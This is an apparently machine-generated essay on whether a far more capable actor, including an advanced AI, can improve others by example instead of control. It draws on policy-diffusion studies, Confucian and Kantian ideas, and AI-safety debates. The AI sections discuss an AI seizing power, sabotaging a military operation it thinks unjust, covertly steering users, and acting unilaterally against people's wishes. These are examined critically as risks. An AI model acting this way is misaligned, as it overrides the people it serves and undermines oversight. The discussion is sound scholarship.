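# Can a more capable actor improve others by example rather than control?

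## What counts as improving others by example?

To influence others by example is to do something well in the open and leave them free to copy it. Confucian writers recommended this to rulers more than two thousand years ago, Immanuel Kant gave it a part in his plan for ending war, and Americans have long argued over whether the United States should spread democracy by example or by intervening abroad. Political scientists study a closely related process called policy diffusion, in which one government's policy choices affect the choices of others. The question of example or control now arises for artificial intelligence too. An AI far more capable than the people around it might be able to greatly improve their lives, and it matters whether it would do so by taking charge or mainly by showing what works.

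A "superior actor" is any agent much more capable than those it might influence, whether a state, a firm, a person or an AI. "Superior" refers only to ability. A superior actor may have worse values than its neighbours, and its ability gives it many ways to get what it wants from them.

### From example to force

Example, or demonstration, means doing something openly so that others can see how it is done and what follows, with no threat or payment attached, so those who ignore it lose nothing they had before. For instance, a city that has halved its road deaths by lowering speed limits and rebuilding its worst junctions might want neighbouring towns to do the same. Its council can continue this work in public, publish its crash figures, including those for bad years, and let visiting engineers walk the junctions and ask whatever they like.

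Next, the council can argue. It sends its engineers to the towns' meetings to explain why the same junctions would work there, and the towns can check the reasons and reject them. If that fails, the council can try inducement, which means offering a benefit on condition that the other side changes its behaviour. For example, it could offer to pay half the cost of new junctions in any town that adopts its speed limit. A town may then take the money without believing that the changes would make its roads safer. The council would be manipulating the towns if it left the bad years out of the crash figures, or funded a parents' campaign in the next town and let everyone think it was local. It could also threaten to close a shared bridge to drivers from any town that keeps its old limit. Finally, it could use force by taking over the towns' roads and putting up the signs itself.

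These methods differ in how they affect a town's options and its beliefs about them. Example and honest argument add information without changing the options, while an inducement adds an option. Manipulation also leaves the options unchanged, but it distorts the town's beliefs about them. A threat makes an existing option worse, and force removes it. "Control" means threats, force and any other removal of options. The ladder therefore ranks methods only roughly by how much freedom the town loses. A modest grant, openly offered, does a town less harm than a convincing lie, but a large grant may leave a bankrupt town very little real choice. Argument can also be hard to distinguish from manipulation, because a town with no engineer of its own cannot easily tell a sound case from one that is merely clever.

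Few actors use only one of these means, so the useful question about a real case is which one caused most of the change. A workable test is to ask whether most of the change would still have happened without the threats, payments and hidden steering. If so, it came mainly from example, or from example and open argument, which usually occur together.

The test should count only changes that would not have happened without the superior actor. Suppose ten towns lower their limits after the city has published its results and offered its grant, and seven of them would have done so without the grant. Suppose also that five of those seven would have lowered their limits even if the city had done nothing, because speed cameras had become cheap and the whole region was buying them. Then the city made a difference to five towns, two by example and three only with the help of money. The case therefore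 fails the test, although it would seem to pass if all seven towns were counted as following the city's example.

Nobody can directly observe what would have happened otherwise. Political scientists face the same difficulty when neighbouring countries adopt similar laws. Gilardi (2012) explains in *Transnational diffusion* that a cluster of similar policies may come from countries influencing one another, or from a shock that hit them all at once. What counts as a copy also matters. Gilardi uses political scientist Kurt Weyland's distinction between a "model", which is one specific design, and a "principle", a general guideline that many designs could satisfy. Chile's private pension system of the 1980s was a model, likely to be adopted elsewhere with little change, while universal health coverage is a principle that countries carry out in very different ways. Counting how many towns built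 the city's junctions would therefore miss a town that built none but may still have taken from the city the principle that a driver's mistake should not kill anyone.

Many cases mix example with control, partly because an actor capable enough to set an impressive example usually also has money and force, and others know it. For instance, Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett write in *The Global Diffusion of Markets and Democracy* that some observers attribute the worldwide turn towards free markets and democracy in the late twentieth century to American rewards and threats, including threats of military force, while others think globalisation forced countries to compete with one another. Both explanations are compatible with some governments also having liked what they saw elsewhere.

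Example is also harder to tell from payment when the recipient already wanted the change. Gilardi describes national governments that use pressure from the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank as cover for reforms they want but voters dislike. A mayor who had wanted lower speed limits for years might be glad to tell angry drivers that the grant required them. Although the example persuaded the mayor, this counts as payment under the test. That is strict but probably right, since the limits would have stayed as they were without the money.

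### Four ways in which policies spread

Research on diffusion has its own vocabulary for why one government follows another. Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett's *Introduction* to a 2006 symposium on the spread of liberalism set out four explanations, and most later work falls under the same headings:

- Learning is copying because the results seen elsewhere changed one's beliefs about what works.
- Emulation is copying because the model is prestigious or expected, whatever its results.
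- Competition is copying a rival in order to attract or keep investment, trade or other resources.
- Coercion is the imposition of a policy by a powerful state or international organisation, often through conditionality, which makes aid, loans or membership depend on specified reforms.

Learning clearly counts as influence by example. In Gilardi's example, officials who are unsure whether banning smoking in bars will reduce smoking or only move it elsewhere can look at cigarette sales in countries that already have a ban. How much they change their minds depends on how consistent the foreign results are and how strong their own opinions already were.

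Emulation counts too, since it needs neither threat nor payment, but the results of the policy play no part in it. A prestigious actor can spread its mistakes this way as easily as its successes. Gilardi mentions a Venezuelan tax law that may be the extreme case of uncritical copying. Its drafters copied Mexico's blacklist of foreign countries so literally that the text referred to the wishes of the Mexican legislature, and because Venezuela was on Mexico's list, Venezuela blacklisted itself. The drafters can hardly have chosen the list by studying how well it had worked in Mexico. An example therefore *improves* others only if what they copy is better for them than what they had. There is real reason to worry that it won't be, since Garrett, Dobbin and Simmons, summing up the studies in their volume, found strong support for competition and emulation and thought that textbook rational learning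 was too much to expect of governments.

Coercion does not count. Gilardi would leave it out of diffusion altogether because it works from the top down rather than between equals, and he includes it only because so many colleagues do. The category is also broader than the everyday word. *The Global Diffusion of Public Policies* (Dobbin, Simmons and Garrett, 2007) includes promises of aid in it, along with threats of sanctions. The ladder above puts these on separate rungs because turning down an offer of aid leaves a government where it was before, while defying a threat can leave it worse off.

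Competition is the hard case. Tax is the standard illustration. One country cuts its rate to attract investment, and its neighbours must cut theirs or watch capital leave. All of them might prefer higher rates all round, yet each does better by going a little lower than the rest, which is the logic of the prisoner's dilemma. No one has threatened anyone. The neighbour is free to keep its old rate, but keeping it now costs more than it did, and the cost comes from the rival's success. (In practice domestic politics has held back any general race to the bottom, as Gilardi notes, so the pressure has limits.)

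One way to sort such cases is to ask whether the copier would keep the policy if the rival dropped it. Suppose families start moving to the city with the safe streets, and a nearby town lowers its speed limits to keep its residents. If the city went back to fast traffic, the town would probably keep its lower limits, because its residents turned out to like the safer streets. Competition worked as a form of example here, because it led the town to consider a policy that was worth having anyway. By contrast, a country that cut its taxes only to match a neighbour would gladly raise them again if the neighbour did, so it was responding to pressure, even though nobody applied that pressure on purpose.

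Some cases are hard to sort even this way. When California tightened its rules on car emissions in the 1970s and again in the 1990s, manufacturers had to comply or lose a market they depended on. David Vogel, who named this the "California effect", argued that foreign producers in the same position then press their own governments for stricter standards, since their exports already meet them. Standards rise abroad, though the government that acted first has made rules only for its own territory. But this depends on the size of the market. A small state with the same rules and equally clean air would have set just as good an example, and carmakers could have ignored it. The more others depend on dealing with an actor, the less its conduct at home can be merely an example to them. Gilardi leaves open how to judge such improvements, which come from outside market pressure rather than a democratic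 decision.

### Where the idea comes from

The *Analects* is a collection of sayings that the followers of Confucius put together over two or three centuries, and Eno (2015) warns in *The Analects of Confucius* that little of it reliably records his own words. According to saying 2.3, people ruled by policies and punishments "will evade them and have no shame", whereas people ruled by virtue and *li*, the inherited forms of ritual and good conduct, acquire a sense of shame and fulfil their roles. This is partly a claim about enforcement, since people who behave well only for fear of punishment have every reason to look for ways to escape it.

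Saying 12.19 famously compares the gentleman's influence on the people to wind blowing on grass, "forcing it to bend", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confucius* paraphrases it. The image fits poorly with the idea that example leaves others free, since grass cannot choose whether to bend. The virtuous ruler also does not give up command. In saying 13.3, Confucius complains of misdirected punishments, which implies that properly directed ones are acceptable. Saying 13.16 comes closer to example in the strict sense. Asked about good government, Confucius answers that those nearby are pleased and "those far distant come". People far away do not live under the ruler's punishments, and they come because of what they have heard.

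Kant's *Perpetual Peace* (1795) applied the idea to states rather than subjects. One of its articles forbids states to interfere by force in one another's constitutions. Kant argued that a lawless state does its neighbours no wrong by its bad example, and that the evils it has fallen into should serve them as a warning. If by luck a powerful and enlightened people made itself a republic, he thought, it would incline to peace, because the citizens who must consent to a war also pay for it. Such a republic could set a good example, serving as a "fulcrum" for a federation that other states would join one after another. The federation would have no power over its members beyond securing their freedom.

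The neighbouring states in Kant's scheme do more than copy, however. They get security on the condition that they join an arrangement with other states. Kant also held that each state may, for its own safety, demand that others enter such an arrangement with it. His scheme rules out force but allows conditional benefits and demands as well as example.

The American version is the most explicit about the choice. On 4 July 1821, when many Americans were calling for aid to the Greek revolt against Turkish rule, Secretary of State John Quincy Adams said in his *Speech to the U.S. House of Representatives* that America "goes not abroad in search of monsters to destroy". It would help the general cause of freedom by its voice and "the benignant sympathy of her example". His reasons mostly concerned what intervention does to the country that intervenes. America would be drawn into wars of greed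 and ambition fought under the banner of freedom, and its policy would change "from liberty to force" without anyone noticing. It might come to rule the world and no longer rule itself. Adams was no isolationist, and he supported American expansion in the disputes with Mexico and over Spanish Florida. The historian Walter McDougall, whose work Bunk's *Whither, America?* reviews, once described the nineteenth-century United States as a country that only exemplified liberty, but later came close to retracting that description.

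Brands (1998) named the two sides. "Exemplarists" hold that America chiefly owes the world the example of a well-functioning democracy, while "vindicationists" answer that force must sometimes supplement a good example. Monten, in *The Roots of the Bush Doctrine* (2005), treats the two as rival theories of cause and effect. Exemplarists think democracy is fragile and hard to transplant, so outside power can do little to create it. They add that the armies and strong executives the attempt requires erode liberty at home and so spoil the example. Even Alexander Hamilton, who favored strong government, called standing armies "engines of despotism". Vindicationists think that waiting for others to copy America is slow at best and utopian at worst. They also trust American power more than any other, because they think liberal values and a divided government keep it from being abused. Much of the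 dispute is therefore about whether outsiders can build good institutions at all, and whether the powerful are right to trust themselves.

Monten then raises the possibility that exemplarism was only ever a "weapon of the weak". The founders led a poor and disunited country that could not have remade Europe even if it had wanted to. By 1885 the United States had overtaken Britain in its share of world manufacturing, and in 1898 it fought Spain and went on to try to establish democracy in the Philippines. This roughly matches realist theories of international politics, in which a state's ambitions grow with its power. Monten accepts that power was necessary for the change but denies that it was sufficient. Beliefs also had to change, from the founders' pessimism about human nature to the Progressive movement's confidence that purposeful government could speed up progress. Even so, the United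 States did not keep its restraint once it became powerful. One country's history cannot settle the matter, but restraint in an actor that has no other choice is weak evidence about what it will do once it has one.

An advanced AI would be in the strong position from the start. Even if it could out-argue, outspend or overpower the people around it, could it still do most of its good by letting them see what it does and what results, then letting them decide whether to copy it? The test is the same as for the city and its neighbours, except that hidden steering by an AI may be much harder to detect and remove than a council's falsified crash figures.

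## Why might an advanced AI prefer example to intervention?

In December 2008, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson were debating, on a blog they shared, how suddenly an AI might pull ahead of everyone else. Yudkowsky thought a single AI might improve itself so fast that nobody could stop it, so its makers needed to give it good goals. Hanson thought this unlikely, and added that many people would see an attempt to build such an AI as an act of war against them, however kind its goals. Yudkowsky replied with a post called "Not Taking Over the World", in which he asked Hanson what he would do if someone granted him unlimited power and he wanted to avoid taking over the world.

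### Doing nothing is also a choice

Yudkowsky argues against the obvious option of doing nothing with unlimited power, because it leaves people sick and poor when helping them would require no sacrifice. He compares anyone who chooses it to the God in Epicurus's puzzle about evil, who is able to prevent evil but not willing. Someone with unlimited power also cannot use rulers' usual excuses that they had no choice or needed to watch opponents in case they rebelled. The only excuse left for not helping is that one *shouldn't* help, which Yudkowsky thinks is harder to establish.

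He concedes that murderers would still be responsible for their murders, and that calling inaction a takeover stretches the ordinary meaning of the word. He also makes an exception for people who do nothing because they don't trust themselves not to destroy the world. He thinks they have done the right thing. His scenario assumes that the power has no side effects and unlimited precision. No real actor could count on that, so the exception may cover many real cases.

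Hanson replied in the comments with a story about Tolkien's ring of power. If a deal was impossible and someone else was about to grab the ring, he would grab it himself, provided he thought he would use it better. Then he would "think very very carefully", decide whom to ask for advice, and listen to it. Yudkowsky called this something of an evasion, since Hanson already had the ring in Yudkowsky's scenario, and asked what Hanson would advise if the economist Tyler Cowen had it. "No sudden moves," Hanson answered. He said he couldn't predict what he would conclude after thinking carefully, because if he could, he wouldn't need to do the thinking. That is a fair reason for not giving a conclusion, but it means his advice covers only how to begin.

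Yudkowsky also anticipated the reply that the decision should be left to others. He wrote that anyone who says this should at least explain how it differs from doing nothing. Leading by example is one answer. Suppose an AI discovers a drug that prevents most heart disease. It could keep the discovery to itself or put the drug in everyone's drinking water. It could also open a clinic for volunteers in one city, publish what happened to every patient, including those who got worse, and teach the method to any doctor who asks. People elsewhere would then learn something they did not know, and they would remain free to ignore it. But some will ignore it and die, so the AI still needs a good reason for going no further.

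Such restraint does not seem to be just another way of running the world, even though the AI has decided that everyone shall be free. Yudkowsky rejected that objection in an earlier exchange, writing that one might as well say George Washington was a tyrant who happened to want democracy. Unlike Washington, who gave up his office, however, an AI that merely holds back keeps its power and could change its mind.

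### Humility, caution and asking first

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel thinks there is a significant chance that superintelligent AI would cause human extinction. In *Humble Superintelligence* (2026), he suggests reducing the risk by designing it to be humble, cautious and "multilateral", meaning that it does not act alone.

His argument starts with how a humble agent handles disagreement. Such an agent thinks the other person is wrong but also takes seriously the chance that it is mistaken itself. It can do this even when the other person knows much less. A professor who could easily out-argue a student about Kant can still allow that the student may be right on some point, perhaps by imagining an expert who would take the student's side. A superintelligent AI could likewise imagine another superintelligence that disagreed with it.

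An agent that may be wrong has reason to avoid disruption, even when it believes disruption would be for the best. It should take a small step, then wait and see how others react. It should also seek support before acting, both from people and from AI systems with different designs and goals. Schwitzgebel rules out winning this support by manipulation. The AI may offer information and arguments, but it should present both sides fairly and preferably let rival AIs join the discussion.

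He adds a reason to doubt even a superintelligence's foresight. In a world with several such AIs, each would have to predict what the others will do, and the only way to predict an equal may be to carry out all of its reasoning. An AI already using its full capacity could not do that in time. But this argument depends on there being rivals of roughly equal ability, so it gives much less reason for restraint to an AI without any, which is the case Yudkowsky had in mind.

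Schwitzgebel names two precedents. Edmund Burke, reacting to the French Revolution, held that existing institutions have at least proved they can last, while sudden change has consequences nobody foresees. The ancient Daoists, as Schwitzgebel reads them, valued the patterns of the world, including life and death, for their own sake and distrusted confident judgments about what is best. A Daoist superintelligence might view people as a nature lover views wild animals, and let nature take its "sometimes painful course".

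The Daoist picture should worry people. One reader, Jared Harris, commented that such an AI might preserve what it found beautiful in people against their wishes, or steer them invisibly, like the leader whose people say "We did it ourselves!" Schwitzgebel was inclined to agree. Neither the Burkean nor the Daoist precedent is enough to make an AI prefer example. A Burkean AI could govern everyone so long as it changed things slowly, and a Daoist one could leave people with diseases it knew how to cure. To prefer example, an AI must also care what people would choose for themselves.

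### One mistaken agent can act for everyone

Schwitzgebel also objects to a common way of thinking in ethics, which holds that anyone who calculates that outcome A is better than outcome B should bring about A. If one agent is enough to bring about A, a lone dissenter can impose it on the 99% who prefer B. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) had already named this problem and given a simple mathematical model of it in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

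Suppose several AIs from different developers could each release a gene drive, a genetic change that spreads through a wild species, to wipe out malarial mosquitoes. Suppose also that the release would do more harm than good, with a true value of −1 on some scale. Each AI cares only about the common good and estimates that value independently, with an unbiased random error whose standard deviation is 1. An AI mistakes the release for a good idea if it overestimates the value by more than one standard deviation, which happens about 16% of the time. Because any one AI can act alone, the most optimistic one decides for all of them. The chance that at least one of *N* AIs makes this mistake is 1 − 0.84^*N*, which is about 50% for four AIs, 58% for five and 97% for twenty.

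Bostrom and colleagues propose that agents in this position should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the effect. They could pool their information or hold a vote. Without communicating, they could also each require a higher estimate of an initiative's value before acting. If good and bad initiatives are equally common, four agents do best when each acts only on an estimate above about 1, rather than above 0. In the mosquito case, this cuts the chance of a harmful release from 50% to about 9%, while a release with a true value of +1 would still go ahead 94% of the time. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* similarly argues that agents who allow for their own fallibility can largely escape the problem.

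An AI far more capable than everyone else will make fewer mistakes if its judgments are more accurate, but the number of such AIs still matters. With errors half as large, a single AI would wrongly release the mosquitoes only 2% of the time, but the chance that at least one of twenty would do so is still 37%. The model also assumes that the agents err independently. A thousand copies of one AI would tend to make the same mistake, so they are less dangerous than a thousand separate agents, but a vote among them would catch few of their mistakes.

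Requiring everyone's consent creates the opposite problem. In the Norse myth that Bostrom and colleagues cite, the goddess of the underworld will release the god Baldr only if everything in the world weeps for him, and one giantess refuses. An AI bound by such a rule would leave the decision to the most pessimistic person alive. Example avoids both problems when people can try a policy in one place. Each town decides about its own junctions and can't impose or veto one elsewhere. This doesn't work for a gene drive, which can't be confined to one town.

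Openness can be reckless. In the late 1970s, apparently only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and all four kept it secret. The staff of the *Progressive* magazine then pieced the mechanism together and published it. They meant well, but they could not take it back. For the same reason, an AI would have to keep some of its successes partly hidden, which makes them worse examples because others cannot check how they were achieved.

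### Consent, local knowledge and reversible mistakes

The case for restraint so far depends on the AI being fallible, so it weakens as the AI becomes more reliable. An argument from consent doesn't weaken in this way, because people may object to someone else deciding for them even if the decision is good. Hanson's remark about an act of war did not assume that the AI would rule badly. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a case in which two of the three agents able to undertake an initiative favour it, but almost all of the millions of people it would affect oppose it. They suggest that it might be morally better to count the views of everyone affected.

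Local knowledge is another reason to let people choose. In a later summary of the debate, Hanson imagines somebody who dislikes New York's badly placed roads and subways, builds a much better designed city elsewhere and invites people in. He thinks few would come, because most of what makes a city valuable has built up inside it over time. He was arguing that artificial minds, like cities, are best improved gradually, because nobody knows enough to redesign something so complex all at once. Yudkowsky thought intelligence was more like a car than a city. The point holds for actual cities, whoever was right about minds. An AI might understand road safety better than anyone in a town and still not know that the residents want to keep an awkward square because they hold their market there.

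Some preferences form only after people have tried something, so an advanced AI could not learn them by surveying people beforehand. This is true even though it would probably be better than any human planner at collecting facts about what people want. When towns are free to adopt, change or reject a design, their choices reveal these preferences.

Example also tends to keep mistakes small. If one city's new junctions prove dangerous, the other towns still have their old ones, and engineers can compare the two. If an AI had rebuilt every junction at once, it would be hard to tell whether a later rise in accidents came from the design or from something else. Small trials are not always reversible, though. In 1859 the grazier Thomas Austin brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia, reportedly saying that a few "could do little harm". They multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

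### What waiting costs

About a hundred people die every minute, or roughly a million a week. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the holder of unlimited power could save nearly all of them, so about a million people who could have been saved would die during a week of careful thought. A real AI could prevent far fewer deaths, but if it knew how to prevent even a tenth of them, waiting for others to follow its example would still lead to about five million avoidable deaths a year.

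The people harmed when a good example isn't copied are often not the ones who decide whether to copy it. If a council keeps an old junction and a driver kills a child there, the child had no vote on the council's decision. If a dictator turns down a vaccine that has worked in a neighbouring country, the people who die of the disease did not consent to the refusal. The argument from consent is at its weakest in such cases, because respecting a government's choice can mean ignoring what the people under it want.

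History also gives some support to the opponents of restraint. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds on an admission by Bostrom and colleagues that their rule might not have made the past better. Much of what people now call progress came from dissidents whom most of their contemporaries opposed. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most of those with access to them presumably thought he should not. They reply that successful rebels may be easier to remember than failed ones, and that people in the past may have been too deferential for other reasons. One could add that Ellsberg gave the public information and left it to decide what to do, so his case supports acting alone to inform people much better than acting alone to rule them.

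An AI can also help whoever asks. The heart clinic could treat anyone who came, without conditions, and save many people long before any government copied it. This would prevent much of the harm that restraint would otherwise allow. It would not help people who cannot ask or whose rulers will not let them, and it would not be enough in an emergency that moves faster than people can learn. How much waiting is justified depends on how often the AI would be wrong and whether anyone could undo its mistakes. If it erred once in ten thousand decisions and could reverse every error, letting millions die while governments studied its results would be hard to defend. Nobody knows how often today's AIs would be wrong on decisions that would reshape a society.

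### What AI designers propose

Today's AI models mostly help whoever asks, so their designers argue about how much an AI should do for society without being asked. In *The importance of AI character*, MacAskill and Davidson (2026) contrast "obedient" AI, which follows instructions except for rare refusals, with "ethical" AI, which steers towards the long-term interests of its user or of society. They do not say which is right, and they see dangers in both. If a general planning a coup tells an obedient AI to make a new regiment loyal to him alone, it may do so. If an ethical AI sabotages a military operation it considers unjust, the government may replace it with one that only follows orders. MacAskill and Davidson suggest working out in advance which behaviour a broad coalition of powerful groups would accept, which they call "compromise alignment".

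The research group Forethought leans towards more initiative. Its *AI should be a good citizen, not just a good assistant* argues for "proactive prosocial drives", which are dispositions to benefit people other than the user, even at a slight disadvantage to the user, and by more than refusing harmful requests. For instance, an AI planning a housing development might point out a flood risk and suggest better drainage without being asked. In the example of the city and its neighbours, this corresponds to open argument. But Forethought also suggests that users might collectively want AIs to "gently steer" them in a prosocial direction, which could be manipulation if the steering were hidden.

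One objection is that these drives impose a company's values on its customers. Some may want an assistant that just does what they ask, and may switch to a competitor to get one. Forethought answers that companies should choose only uncontroversial drives and publish them. A reader replied that no social drive is uncontroversial. That overstates it, since hardly anyone would object to a warning about floods, but there may be few such cases.

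An AI that wants society to flourish might seize power to make that happen. Forethought therefore prefers giving AI virtues and simple rules rather than goals, and would rank them below honesty and human oversight. The same distinction applies to leading by example, because an AI whose goal is for others to copy it has a motive to exaggerate its successes or push people into following, which it would not have if it worked openly and reported its failures simply out of habit.

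Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026) includes draft instructions that make the AI an adviser, "not a decision-maker". In one scenario, a senator's aide asks which health bills have the best political prospects. The ideal response answers the question first, then openly flags a pandemic bill as important even though it would not win votes.

OpenAI's Model Spec, as Forethought quotes it, is stricter. It forbids the AI from taking actions aimed directly at benefiting humanity unless someone explicitly tells it to, and from steering users towards its own agenda, even by selective emphasis.

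Anthropic's guidance for its AI, Claude, falls between the two. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write that Claude may voice concerns about a user's decision but should respect the user's right to make it. They want Claude to care about users' wellbeing without being paternalistic. They also agree with Yudkowsky that inaction has downsides, writing that "unhelpfulness is never trivially 'safe'". For now, though, they want Claude to put human oversight above its own ethical judgment, even when it is confident in that judgment, because imperfect training could have given it bad values without anyone noticing. This resembles Yudkowsky's exception for those who distrust themselves, though here the distrust comes from the AI's developers.

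In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany complains that the constitution avoids some hard questions, including what happens when Claude's expected loyalty to Anthropic conflicts with its commitment to an environment in which people can trust what they learn. This question matters for any AI that leads by example, because its successes are also advertising for the company that sells it.

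Microsoft published a 37-page draft code for its own models on 14 September 2026. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, described it to Reuters as a constitution of sorts for future models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). The draft bans certain actions, and Microsoft asked for feedback on it (Woollacott, *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*, 2026). It is meant to keep humans in meaningful control of superintelligence and to guide development from 2027 (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026). But human control over an AI does not guarantee that the AI will leave people free, since the general's AI might accept shutdown at any moment and still build him a private army.

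None of these documents contains a worked-out theory of leading by example. Askell and colleagues come closest when they write that Claude "can demonstrate what a safe, helpful AI can look like", but that would be an example of how to build an AI, not of how to run a clinic or a town. An AI that tried to lead by example would need to know where it may run a trial, who has to agree to it, and how long to wait if the trial succeeds and nobody copies it.

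## Do governments copy policies because they worked elsewhere?

Political scientists have spent decades measuring how governments copy one another, which provides some evidence on how often governments adopt a policy that succeeded elsewhere and how long they take. Much of this evidence comes from American cities and states, where many similar governments can pass the same kind of law at different times.

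### How researchers detect copying

The usual tool is an event-history model, which estimates the chance that a government adopts a policy in a given year if it has not already done so. A government that adopts the policy drops out of the data. A common version of the model is:

log [ *p*(*i*,*t*) / (1 − *p*(*i*,*t*)) ] = *a*(*t*) + *b* · *x*(*i*,*t*) + *c* · Σ *w*(*i*,*j*) · *y*(*j*,*t*−1)

Here *p*(*i*,*t*) is the chance that government *i* adopts the policy in year *t*. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of adoption, which are *p*(*i*,*t*) divided by the chance that the government does not adopt. On the right, *a*(*t*) covers anything that affects every government in that year, such as national news. The term *x*(*i*,*t*) represents the government's own traits, such as its income, and *b* measures how much they affect the odds.

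The last term detects copying. For every other government *j*, *y*(*j*,*t*−1) is 1 if *j* already had the policy the year before and 0 otherwise. The weight *w*(*i*,*j*) is how much *j*'s choice should matter to *i*, and Σ sums over all the other governments. If *c* is above zero, government *i* is more likely to adopt the policy when others already have it, even after allowing for the year and *i*'s own traits.

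Researchers choose the weights to fit a theory of why governments copy. To test for competition, they can count only places close enough to take a town's customers. To test for emulation, they might count only the big city the town looks up to, and to test for learning, only the places where the policy achieved its aims. They can then put several of these weighted sums into one model and see which still predict adoption.

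Researchers using the model can still mistake governments' separate responses to a shared shock for copying. Maggetti and Gilardi (2016), in *Problems (and solutions) in the measurement of policy diffusion mechanisms*, compare such governments to people opening umbrellas when it starts to rain. Suppose doctors publish alarming findings about second-hand smoke, and councils with well-educated voters react first. Because well-educated suburbs tend to be near one another, a map would show smoking bans spreading outwards from a few towns, even if no council had heard of any other's ban. A researcher who left education out of *x* would count this pattern as copying. Simmons and colleagues therefore take independent decisions as their null hypothesis, which researchers must rule out before they can conclude that a policy diffused.

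One safeguard against mistaking similarity for influence is to look for copying where none is expected. Gilardi (2016), in *Four Ways We Can Improve Policy Diffusion Research*, describes a study in which laws against human trafficking spread between countries connected by many roads, as one would expect if traffickers drive to wherever the law is weaker. The same roads did not predict the spread of laws on money laundering, which does not depend on road travel. Gilardi's own work found that more women stand for office after women win elsewhere, but found no such effect on the number of male candidates. Such tests help, but Gilardi also cites scholars who see little or no hope of separating influence from similarity without an experiment.

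### Smoking laws in 675 American cities

Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, applied this kind of model to all 675 US cities with at least 50,000 people in 2000. They followed three kinds of law from 1975 to 2000: limits on smoking in government buildings, limits on smoking in restaurants, and rules that make it harder for young people to buy cigarettes. They controlled for city traits such as size, income and education, and for the strength of the tobacco lobby in each city's state.

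They measured four mechanisms. For learning, they used the share of the state's population that already lived under such a law. For competition, they divided the total population of cities within ten miles that lacked the law by the city's own population. They chose ten miles because diners seldom travel further for a meal. If a town and a neighboring city five times its size both lack the law, the town scores 5 and the city scores 0.2. For imitation, their word for emulation, they recorded whether the nearest bigger city in the state had the law, such as San Francisco for Oakland. For coercion, they recorded whether the state had its own law and whether it had barred cities from passing theirs.

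The table gives the change in a city's odds of adopting a law in a given year. The last column, calculated from their coefficients, accounts for all four mechanisms at once.

| Mechanism | Change in circumstances | Effect on its own | Effect allowing for the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | 10 percentage points more of the state's people live under the law | +49% | +38% |
| Competition | One standard deviation more people nearby without the law | −33% | −26% |
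| Imitation | Nearest bigger city has the law | about three times as likely | +58% |
| Coercion | State has its own law | −26% | −29% |
| Coercion | State bars local laws | −94% | −94% |

These percentages apply to a small base. In an average year, a city without one of these laws had about a 1.5% chance of passing it. A 38% rise in the odds lifts that to about 2.1%, which is a small difference in a single year. Over 25 years, though, it would raise the share of cities with the law from about 31% to 40%.

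Most of the apparent imitation disappeared once Shipan and Volden accounted for learning, so a study that looked only at big neighbours would have badly overstated imitation. Competition discouraged cities from restricting smoking, since councils feared that smokers would eat in the next town. This fear could delay a good policy everywhere, with each council waiting for the others to act first.

The smaller drop in the coercion result may have little to do with force, because a city whose state has already restricted smoking has less need for its own law. Barring local laws is control in the full sense, and the tobacco industry lobbied states to do it. It had a far larger effect than any example, but the effect was to stop cities from acting. In North Carolina, the legislature gave local governments three months to pass rules before its ban on local rules took effect. They passed 89 in that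 time, compared with 16 in all the years before.

Shipan and Volden expected imitation to fade sooner than learning or competition. They reasoned that a council that wants to resemble a bigger city will copy it at once or move on to something else. Evidence about a law's effects takes years to arrive and stays useful afterwards, and competitive pressure lasts as long as the neighbours' policies do. To test this, they looked at whether cities responded to what other cities had done two years earlier. The effect of imitation fell by almost half and was barely distinguishable from zero, while the effects of learning and competition each fell by less than a quarter.

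Larger cities seemed better at learning, probably because their staffs are bigger and more professional. For every extra percentage point of the state's population under a law, the odds of adoption rose by 3.2% in a city of 50,000 and by 4.7% in a city of 500,000. Smaller cities, which seemed less able to judge an example, were more likely to copy one for the sake of appearances. Having a bigger neighbour with the law raised the odds by 59% in the smaller city and by 34% in the larger one, and the effect vanished at about 1.2 million people. Fear of losing customers to a neighbour of equal size stopped affecting adoption at about 147,000 people.

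All this is weaker evidence of learning than it may seem. Shipan and Volden measured the *opportunity* to learn, since no one had city-by-city figures on how well the laws worked. They defend this by noting that cities rarely repealed the laws and that health researchers found them effective. But the numbers would be the same if councils had simply copied other cities without considering whether the laws worked. This problem is common. Gilardi summarises a review of more than 100 diffusion studies, in which researchers used one of six standard indicators to measure learning 47 times. The indicator was the policy's success in only 18 of those cases. One study of health insurance for poor children did measure success, and found that American states were more likely to imitate programmes that had got more children insured at low cost.

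### What officials do with evidence

Experiments avoid the umbrella problem because they randomly assign who sees the evidence. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments run with Brazil's national association of municipalities.

In one experiment, 764 officials from 579 municipalities, most of them mayors, guessed how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own town. They also held tickets for a lottery whose prize was a trip to the United States, and could spend them to learn what a trial of such a programme had found. On average they gave up tickets worth about $36. Those who saw a result moved their estimates towards it, though about a quarter did not change theirs. They trusted large studies more than small ones, but by less than a standard statistical rule implies. A study in Colombia had about 11 times as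 many participants as one in Jamaica, so under that rule officials should have given it about 11 times the weight relative to their earlier opinion. They gave it 1.8 times the weight.

The other experiment tested whether evidence changes policy. The researchers randomly selected 881 of 1,818 mayors attending a convention and invited them to a 45-minute session on reminder letters to taxpayers. A local instructor presented trials showing that the letters get more people to pay, and handed out a summary. Nobody offered the mayors money or put pressure on them. About 38% of those invited came.

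Interviewers phoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later, without knowing which mayors had been invited. In the comparison group, 32% used some form of reminder. Attending the session raised that share by about 10 percentage points, although the margin of error runs from roughly zero to 21. Tax officials reported much the same increase as mayors, which makes it less likely that the mayors were saying what the researchers wanted to hear. The officials' beliefs about the letters had also become more accurate, so the information had spread within town halls.

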